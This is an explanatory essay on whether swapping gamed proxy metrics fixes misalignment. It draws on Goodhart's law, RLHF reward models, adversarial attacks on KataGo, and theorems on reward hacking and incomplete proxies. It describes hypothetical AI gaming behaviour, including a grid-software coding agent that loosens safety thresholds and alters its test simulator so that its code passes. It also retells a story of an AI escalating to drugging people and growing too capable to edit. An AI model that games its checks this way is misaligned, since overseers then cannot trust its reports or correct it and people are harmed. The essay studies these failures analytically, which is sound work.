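# Does replacing a gamed proxy metric fix misalignment or only relocate it?

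## What a proxy metric is, and what would count as fixing one

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, a video site wants to give viewers something of value but cannot observe value, so it ranks videos by what it can count. YouTube's search results and suggestions once favoured videos that drew views, which rewarded uploaders for thumbnails that attracted clicks to videos people then abandoned. YouTube (2012) told creators that it now favoured videos that kept people watching. According to Business Insider, the company had seen continued watching as "a better estimate of the value they were getting". YouTube noted in the same announcement that some creators were already making their videos shorter or longer, hoping to suit the system.

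People disagree about what replacing a gamed metric achieves. Some think each replacement only moves the failure somewhere else. Others think successive replacements get closer to the goal. A third group blames the maximizing, or what the metric's owner actually wants, rather than the metric.

The goal is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the YouTube case, the goal is viewers who are glad they watched, and views and watch time are proxies for it. The gap is the difference between a proxy's value and how well the site serves the goal. Nobody can calculate it by subtraction, because minutes and gladness share no unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters about any proxy is how well it guides choices among the available options. An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal, such as using a misleading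 thumbnail, whether a person or an algorithm discovers it. A swap is any replacement, reweighting or retraining of the proxy in response to an exploit.

Optimization pressure is how hard a system pushes to raise its proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this precise by keeping only the top fraction α of options, ranked by proxy score, so pressure increases as α shrinks. Picking the best of ten million videos applies far more pressure than picking the best of ten, and the same proxy can work for ten videos but fail for ten million.

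### Proxies that a machine learns

Developers of language models can't automatically count a chatbot's helpful replies the way a site counts views and minutes, so they train a proxy for helpfulness. Their procedure involves two models.

The policy is the model that developers want to improve. For a chatbot, it is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible replies to a user's message and draws one. Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Any rule for choosing outputs or actions is a policy, including a video site's ranking algorithm.

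People cannot read every reply that training generates, so developers show raters a limited number of pairs, ask which reply is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88 percent. The reward model also scores kinds of reply that no rater ever saw, and those scores are extrapolations.

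Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm repeatedly shifts the policy toward replies that scored well. Developers usually have the policy maximize the average of r minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A large β limits how strongly the policy is optimized for r. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the difficulty is that the policy maximizes a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. Enough optimization can lead to overoptimization, where the proxy keeps rising while the goal gets worse. Developers who catch an exploit can collect new judgements on the offending replies and retrain the reward model, which swaps one proxy for another, as the move from views to watch time did.

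### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on estimating how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship for the Bank's preferred measure of money looked stable in 1970 but broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls that the relationship almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money a central bank had chosen as its indicator. This led him to remark at a 1975 conference in Australia, in what he calls a "jocular footnote", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Goodhart's law is about a statistical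 relationship and doesn't imply that the goal itself must suffer.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, did make that claim. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had the idea first, and describes the concern as participants learning to exploit a measure.

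The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities. It is broader than either predecessor because it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and any mention of who does what to the measure.

Taken literally, Goodhart's law claims too much. A proxy M can be written as the goal G plus an error ξ, so M = G + ξ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* examines what happens to G as selection on M grows stronger, and the result depends on how common extreme values are. When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high M usually reflects a very high G, and optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero, and further optimization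 achieves nothing. If extreme errors are more common still, the expected value of the goal falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the two extremes, in which optimizing the proxy can either maximize the goal or minimize it. These results rest on assumed distributions, and a designer seldom knows which one applies, because everyday use of a proxy produces few of the extreme cases that would show it.

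### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates each with an example based on the correlation between height and basketball skill.

Regressional failure is the simplest kind. Selecting for an imperfect proxy means selecting partly for its error. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is a good deal shorter. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of m is m × σ²_G/(σ²_G + σ²_ξ), where σ²_G and σ²_ξ are the variances of the goal and the error. If the variances are equal, then on average, half of a high score is error. Cutting the error variance to a quarter raises the goal's share of the score from 50 to 80 percent,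 but no inexact proxy raises it to 100, so a better proxy reduces this failure without eliminating it. The failure is also mild because, as Garrabrant points out, the option with the highest score is still the best bet when nothing else is wrong.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height may predict athletic ability in the ordinary range, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the designers fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, and more data from the extremes will repair it. Sometimes the relationship itself changes past a threshold, as when a wind gauge reads low at speeds above its design tolerance. A better proxy fixes the failure only as far out as its designers have observations, and a stronger optimizer may go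 further. The other remedy is to optimize less hard, which is one reason *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as over-optimization mistakes that people ought to be able to avoid.

Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball to grow. In Manheim's more realistic example, pupils at the front of the class get better grades, so a teacher moves the weakest pupils forward, and the correlation probably disappears. A proxy based on what causes learning, such as attention or motivation, would hold up. A better proxy therefore fixes this kind of failure, provided that someone can identify the causes, which Manheim concedes is hard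 in general.

The last of the four mechanisms is adversarial. Other people, with aims of their own, learn what the selector rewards and supply it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. Using a tape measure stops that lie but doesn't remove the motive to cheat in another way. A new proxy is least likely to cure this mechanism, and Manheim's suggested defences (secret metrics, random weights, a metric chosen after the fact) all work by making the proxy harder to target. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, show theoretically that when the cost of manipulation is known and takes certain forms, a designer can compute how people would game each candidate formula, judge the formula on the gamed data, and so arrive at manipulation-proof predictions. However, a platform facing inventive strangers rarely knows that cost.

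An exploit in RLHF need not be adversarial. A policy with no goal beyond its score can drift into strange replies that the reward model overrates, and extremal failure is enough to explain this. Manheim also notes that no metric can fix an incoherent goal, such as that of a committee whose members want incompatible things.

### Kinds of swap

Owners of a proxy metric can respond to an exploit in several ways, some of which add more than others to what the system can detect. A new measure adds information the old one lacked. For example, watch time shows whether people stay after clicking, which a click count can't show.

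Changing the weights on a metric's existing measures doesn't add anything the metric left out. In Manheim's example, a school's results are half reading scores and half arithmetic scores, and any other split would still give science, art and physical education no weight. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject can be worth adding, because schools soon exhaust the easy gains in the subjects that already count.

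An added penalty discourages only exploits that someone has already recognized. Manheim recommends imagining the likely exploits before adopting a metric, but warns against writing a rule for each one because, for example, teachers bound by too many rules lose the freedom to teach well.

Designers can retrain a learned measure without describing the exploit, as long as raters mark down examples of it. The correction may then spread to similar cases that nobody labelled, which is the method's main appeal, or it may change scores that were already accurate.

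### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A series of swaps can converge, with each swap leaving a smaller gap than the one before. It can relocate the problem, when a swap stops one exploit but a comparable loss appears elsewhere. Or it can cycle, when a swap brings back a failure that an earlier swap had removed.

An invented example shows how similar these look from inside. A site can promote one of three videos. The last column comes from a survey that the ranking does not use.

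| Per 100 times shown | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Minutes, at most 4 per click | Minutes, at most ½ per click | Viewers glad a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with misleading thumbnail | 30 | ½ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Short explainer | 12 | 4 | 48 | 48 | 6 | 9 |
| Padded serial | 10 | 15 | 150 | 40 | 5 | 2 |

A site that ranks by clicks promotes the misleading clip. When it switches to total minutes watched, the padded serial wins. Minutes rise from 15 to 150 and the misleading thumbnail is gone, but the number of glad viewers falls from 3 to 2, so this is relocation. If the site then counts at most half a minute per click, the new score triples, from 5 to 15, but the misleading clip returns to the top because so tight a cap makes watch time effectively a click count. With a cap of four minutes instead, the explainer wins and glad viewers rise to 9, a step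 toward convergence. This is the only swap that helps, yet its new score rises by just a fifth, the smallest proportional gain of the three.

The new proxy's score rises in all three cases because the system now optimizes for it. YouTube reported that watch time went up as soon as it began to favour watch time, and took this as a sign of happier viewers, but watch time would have gone up whether or not viewers were happier.

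Telling the outcomes apart requires a held-out measure, meaning a measure of the goal that nothing is optimized against. Garrabrant suggests optimizing with one proxy and estimating the result with a second whose errors are independent of the first's, as machine-learning teams do when they set aside data for testing. The owner does not simply optimize the second proxy because it is usually too slow or too expensive. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journals, which would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it but cannot. A survey would also stop being held out once it was used to steer the ranking. The same thing happens more slowly if managers try twenty swaps and keep whichever does best in the survey.

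Independence can fail quietly. A survey that reaches only people still using the site will miss everyone the padded serial drove away.

The result also depends on when it is measured. Suppose nobody had yet made the padded serial when the site moved to total minutes. The explainer would have come top, and a survey in the first month would have found 9 glad viewers, up from 3. A year later, once creators had learned what ranked well, the same survey would have found 2. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will actually face, and Manheim advises owners to schedule reviews of a metric even when it works well at the start.

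## The view that a new proxy only moves the failure

People who hold this view accept that replacing a proxy can stop an exploit, but they think that whatever made the exploit rewarding is still there, so a strong enough optimizer will find another one that scores nearly as well. They support this with an informal argument about patches and several theorems about proxies that leave something out.

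### Forbidding one exploit at a time

The informal argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. After its programmers give it more computing power, it discovers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize drugging people by force, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then running advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty the AI goes back to taking out the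 garbage, and all seems well until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit. It then finds that it can alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

In each round, the system picks an exploit because it scores higher than every other available option. The programmers then add a penalty that removes that exploit and whatever else they thought to include. The best remaining option is often similar, because other options usually share the features that made the exploit score well. Sometimes the best remaining option is harmless, like the garbage in the story, but the next increase in capability adds new options and the search starts again.

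The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever scores best, so that it finds another route when one is blocked. Second, the domain must be too complex for anyone to list every option similar to a forbidden one. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer could forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square was almost the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the bad moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to keep patching its goal.

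Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that maximizing an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed". He therefore expected sensible developers to build something else, and wasn't sure he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also end up maximizing something over a rich space of options.

A more direct reply is that a machine might learn the rule behind the patches. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of patches grows. The post suggests giving the robot the whole list as examples and having it infer that it shouldn't break vases. The much harder case it raises is whether a robot could get from patches about vases, cats and paintings to a rule against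 imprisoning small children. One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to fit simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for each colour. Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, for example, "get the button pressed" may fit all the data.

Arbital's entry is pessimistic about learning from examples because human values are complicated. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very irregular, and a few labelled examples wouldn't be enough to define it. Retraining a reward model on bad replies also relies on learning from examples, so its success depends heavily on how far that learning generalizes.

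### Go programs that kept losing to new attackers

The board game Go allows a fairly clean experiment on that question. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. It usually won by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo misjudged but that people can easily learn to spot.

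KataGo's developer patched the program by starting some of its practice games from positions with such rings. The share was 0.08 percent from December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The patched program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. They also tested two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer.

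| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
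| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one that used a different ring of stones. To a person the differences are subtle and don't make the attack any harder to stop, but the defenders had learned specific examples instead of a rule that covered them all. The gift attack was a new kind of failure, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a retrained ring attack to the training set, and by May another ring attack was winning.

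The patches still helped. In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95 percent of the time and kept beating the earlier ones, so old failures didn't come back. New attacks also became harder to find. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, the separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97 percent against the unpatched program at the same setting. The separately trained attacker did win 81 percent when the defender searched only 512 positions. The table's win rates can't be read as a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and that finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks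 might fully protect a Go program.

Later work doesn't settle the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers into a Go network and cut the ring attack's success rate from about 70 percent to 24 percent. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attack, and defences have generally coped well with known attacks. The KataGo project switched its training games to transformer networks in August 2026. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was still vulnerable, although they acknowledged that a much deeper one might not be.

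The Go work is a poor analogy for replacing a metric in one important respect, because nobody replaced a bad measure of winning with a better one. Winning at Go has an exact definition, and KataGo trained on actual wins and losses throughout. The weakness was in KataGo's learned judgement of positions, which resembles a reward model's learned judgement of replies. The experiments show how slowly such a judgement can improve under patching, but they can't show what happens when the measure itself leaves out something that people care about.

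### A model of what a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, but gives a machine a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person always prefers more of any attribute, but limited resources make it impossible to increase all of them indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world gradually within the resource limit, and the proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value.

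Their main example is a content recommendation site whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility, meaning how good the situation is for the designers, is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model requires A² + B² + C² + D² to be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only A and B.

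Suppose the site starts with a chronological feed that has little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7. No attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises A and B together while lowering C and D equally to make room.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
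| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because a small increase in A lowers C by only a seventh as much. When all four attributes equal 5, the exchange is one for one and utility is at its maximum. At A = 7, a small increase in A lowers C by seven times as much. Over the last step in the table, the proxy gains 0.14 while C and D together lose 2. The system keeps optimizing the proxy because C and D don't count toward its score.

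According to Theorem 1 in the paper, if the process settles, every attribute outside the proxy has reached its floor. If diversity were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed space to raise revenue, and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Reaching the floor isn't necessarily harmful, since the floor might be at an acceptable level. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which harm is certain. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. This usually holds when gains in an attribute become less valuable, or require giving up more of the others, as the attribute grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, a low enough floor guarantees that optimization ends at or below any given level of utility, however low.

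The proof considers every possible state at least as good as the level you named. One of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score. From there, the system can score higher still by lowering an omitted attribute a little and raising an included one. The new state can't be acceptable, because it scores higher than every acceptable state. The highest-scoring states are therefore all unacceptable, and a system that keeps raising its score must eventually move into an unacceptable state.

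This reasoning doesn't depend on which attributes the proxy includes, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds for any J attributes the designers choose, including a replacement set. In the example, rewarding the sum of any other two attributes also ends at a utility of 14.1 if the designers leave that proxy in place. Changing the weights on A and B can't help either. If revenue counts three times as much as engagement quality, the system ends at about (9.5, 3.2, 0, 0), where utility is only 12.6.

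Including a third attribute does help in this example. A system that rewards A, B and C equally ends with each of them at 5.8 and D, community well-being, at zero, for a utility of 17.3, up from the original 16. The second condition of Theorem 2 fails here because zero isn't low enough. If community well-being could fall to −2, and letting it fall freed even slightly more space for the other three, the system would lower it to −2 and utility would end at about 15.3, below where it started. Whether a more complete proxy is an improvement therefore depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall, which is an empirical fact that isn't part of the model.

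### When a proxy and a goal can never disagree

A designer might hope to avoid these failures by finding a proxy that is incomplete but safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when one exists. It defines a proxy and a true reward as "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

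The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it ignores the kitchen. Raising that proxy never leaves the owner worse off, because the robot has to clean another rewarded room and can at most skip the kitchen, which is worth the same.

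That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time. The kitchen policy is worth 1 to the owner and the attic policy ½, but their proxy scores are 0 and ½, so the proxy ranks them in the opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie along straight, parallel lines. If the proxy and the true reward increase in even slightly different directions, some change to the policy will raise the proxy and lower the true reward.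 The result still holds when we consider only policies that already score well, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. Safe and incomplete proxies do always exist for a finite list of policies, but training a language model means adjusting probabilities continuously, not choosing from a list.

The result is so general because its standard for an unhackable proxy is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find the pair. Some of these differences don't matter. A dish-washing robot's proxy would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change, but no one expects the robot to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

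*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a later, less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and counts one as hackable only if fully optimizing it gives a worse result than that policy. On the content site, the three-attribute proxy scores its own end point above having all four attributes at 5, while the designers prefer the reverse, so it fails a test like Skalse and colleagues'. But it finishes at 17.3, above the starting 16, so it wouldn't count as hacked on the looser definition. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a swap almost never produces a perfectly safe proxy, but it doesn't show whether the new proxy is less harmful than the old one, which is the difference between relocation and convergence.

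### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their theorems cover objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

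Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any one failure like this after noticing it. But they argue, as Yudkowsky does about rich domains, that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they try to measure where that limit lies. In their comparison, an agent that acts without knowing anything is mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, while an agent that understands the world well and maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange everything, with terrible results. Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels of outcome.

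Their first theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D is how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximizing an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p matters because any single good outcome a designer describes may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly, and it needs roughly 1/p of them.

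The bound can be small. Rewards in the model run from −1 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive if p is far smaller than that, or if D is huge because safe outcomes are extremely rare. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But terabytes is what it takes to record one possible future completely. If a large share of possible futures are safe, identifying a safe one takes far less information.

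The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. In practice, people's preferences for different outcomes are related, and reward models depend on this. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within each cluster and none between clusters. The bound keeps the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay small because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, although the case against learned patches depends heavily on them.

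### What the theorems assume about time

The main objection to using these results against repeated replacement is that none of them covers a series of replacements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theorems about a machine that receives one proxy and optimizes it without limit, and they attribute the harm to choosing an incomplete objective and "leaving it alone". On the content site, designers who stopped the system when all four attributes reached 5 would have kept a utility of 20, the site's maximum. Skalse and colleagues compare pairs of policies without considering whether or when training would reach them. Marklund and colleagues fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and they expect an agent would do better if its objective kept changing in response to feedback.

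Yudkowsky's argument is the only one here that covers several rounds of correcting a proxy, but it is a story with stated conditions rather than a proof. The theorems support the narrower claim that replacing one incomplete proxy with another doesn't make it safe to stop monitoring.

Defenders of the view can answer that watching the system is the difficult part. To stop at 20, the site's designers would have to notice that diversity and well-being had fallen far enough, but they left those attributes out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. They can't tell when to stop from the proxy itself, because it keeps rising after utility peaks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an owner who keeps updating the proxy can guarantee improvement, but their proof assumes that the owner knows which attributes matter most at each step and acts before the system has moved too far.

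## The view that repeated replacement closes the gap

The best argument for repeated replacement comes from the same paper as the theorems against leaving a proxy alone. In its second half, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designers inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and then switch the system off, keep the current proxy or issue a new one. Every proxy is still incomplete, but the designers can choose each one to suit current conditions, and none stays in place long enough to cause its full harm.

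### Rewarding whatever is scarce

The designers choose by comparing sensitivities. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on raising it. On the content site, a small increase in revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) or community well-being (D) raises utility by the size of that increase. The limit applies to the attributes' squares, so the increase uses 2s times that amount of the resource, where s is the attribute's current level. The attribute's sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is highest for scarce attributes.

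At the start, A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, so the sensitivity is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D. According to Theorem 3, if designers can reward only J attributes, they should choose the J with the highest sensitivities. Any small enough change that raises this proxy then raises utility too. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the error from treating sensitivities as fixed grows with the square of its size, so the gain is larger when the change is small. Rewarding C and D at the start would reduce utility from the first step. A proxy that would lead to a bad outcome if never replaced can therefore still raise utility for now, and a designer who knows the sensitivities can tell which proxies do.

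Proposition 4 turns this into a schedule for replacing the proxy. The distance a system can travel between reviews is its speed multiplied by the time between them. If that distance stays within the range where Theorem 3 holds, utility rises in every interval, and the designers switch proxies before the ranking of sensitivities changes.

The timing of replacements makes a large difference. Suppose the site's designers reward revenue and engagement quality until the proxy stops rising, when utility is down to 14.1, and then reward the other two attributes instead. Utility climbs to 20 as all four attributes pass through 5, then falls back to 14.1 as revenue and engagement quality reach zero. If the designers always wait until this point to swap, the cycle repeats indefinitely. They choose the right attributes at every review but don't review often enough.

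The table shows what happens if the designers review more often and always reward the scarcer pair. The worst case occurs when they review just before that pair reaches 5, because they then leave the proxy in place for one interval too many.

| Rise in the rewarded pair between reviews | Levels at the worst point | Lowest utility after first reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 5.5 and 4.4 | 19.9 |
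| 1 | 6 and 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 7 and 1 | 16 |
| Until the proxy stops rising | 7.07 and 0 | 14.1 |

Designers who review after each unit of movement stay above 19.4 once they are near the top. If the system then becomes twice as fast and they leave the same time between reviews, they can lose everything they gained over the original feed.

### Waste, early stops and side effects

Theorem 3 also assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute only as far as it must to raise the ones it is rewarded for. A wasteful system could cut community well-being from 7 to 0 while raising revenue from 1 to 1.01. The proxy would go up slightly, but utility would fall from 16 to about 9. By Proposition 3, designers who can't rule out such waste and want to guard against the worst case should switch the system off immediately. The efficiency assumption is a serious restriction because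 many exploits do a lot of damage for a small gain in the score.

Even with an efficient system, the guarantee can stop holding before the designers reach the best state. It holds only while the J attributes they reward have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest. Suppose the site starts with A, B and C all at 1 and D (well-being) at 9.85, for a utility of 12.8. D is far too plentiful, but A, B and C are tied in sensitivity. If the designers reward A and B, the system might make room for them by lowering C to zero instead of D, and utility would fall to 12.3.

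Proposition 5 removes this problem by limiting side effects. The system must hold every unrewarded attribute at its current level. The designers reward the most and least sensitive attributes, let the system find the best balance between them, and then choose another pair. From the same starting point, they would need three swaps.

| Rewarded pair | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
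| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.8 |
| A and D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| C and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best possible state, given diminishing returns. The timing of reviews also matters much less, because any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in utility while the other attributes are frozen. A late review therefore wastes time but does no harm. The difficulty moves to making a system freeze attributes such as community well-being, which nobody can measure well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a hard problem in its own right.

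Designers may not have to work out sensitivities themselves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a procedure that needs only human comparisons. It starts from a designer's proxy, such as average speed for a fleet of self-driving cars, which the cars might raise by blocking the ramps onto a highway. A person compares the trained policy's behaviour with that of a trusted older policy and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. When the person's choice matches the proxy's ranking, training pushes the correction toward zero. When it doesn't, training mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour. Each new correction must also fit all earlier comparisons, which should make old exploits less likely to return.

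On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch or correcting the proxy in other ways, and it needed far fewer comparisons. A few corrections can be enough when the original proxy is wrong about only a few things. However, the experimenters generated the comparisons with a formula instead of asking people, so the results show that repair works when the judgements are sound on average. They don't show how often people's judgements meet that condition.

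### When people respond to each new model

The discussion so far has considered only how the system reacts to a new proxy. On a platform, creators and users react too, and the owner then retrains on data that their reactions have changed. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this process converges to a stable model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

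Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how steeply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, the distance shrinks every round and the model converges. If ε is larger, the model may never converge.

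Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formula can describe a bank. Half of the bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. The bank predicts that risky applicants will default with probability ½ + θ and safe ones with probability ½ − θ. It charges more when it predicts a higher chance of default, and higher charges cause more defaults. Suppose that risky applicants actually default with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and safe ones with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. A bank that starts at θ = 0 sees default rates of 70 and 30 percent, so it retrains to θ = 0.2. The new predictions change the default rates, so the bank retrains to 0.24, then 0.248, and soon settles at 0.25, where its predictions of 75 and 25 percent match the actual rates.

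They also simulated applicants gaming a lender's model, using credit records from 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. With retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when features were hard to alter, but kept swinging back and forth when they were easy to alter. Retraining can therefore keep up with gaming, at least in a simulation where applicants always respond to a given model in the same way.

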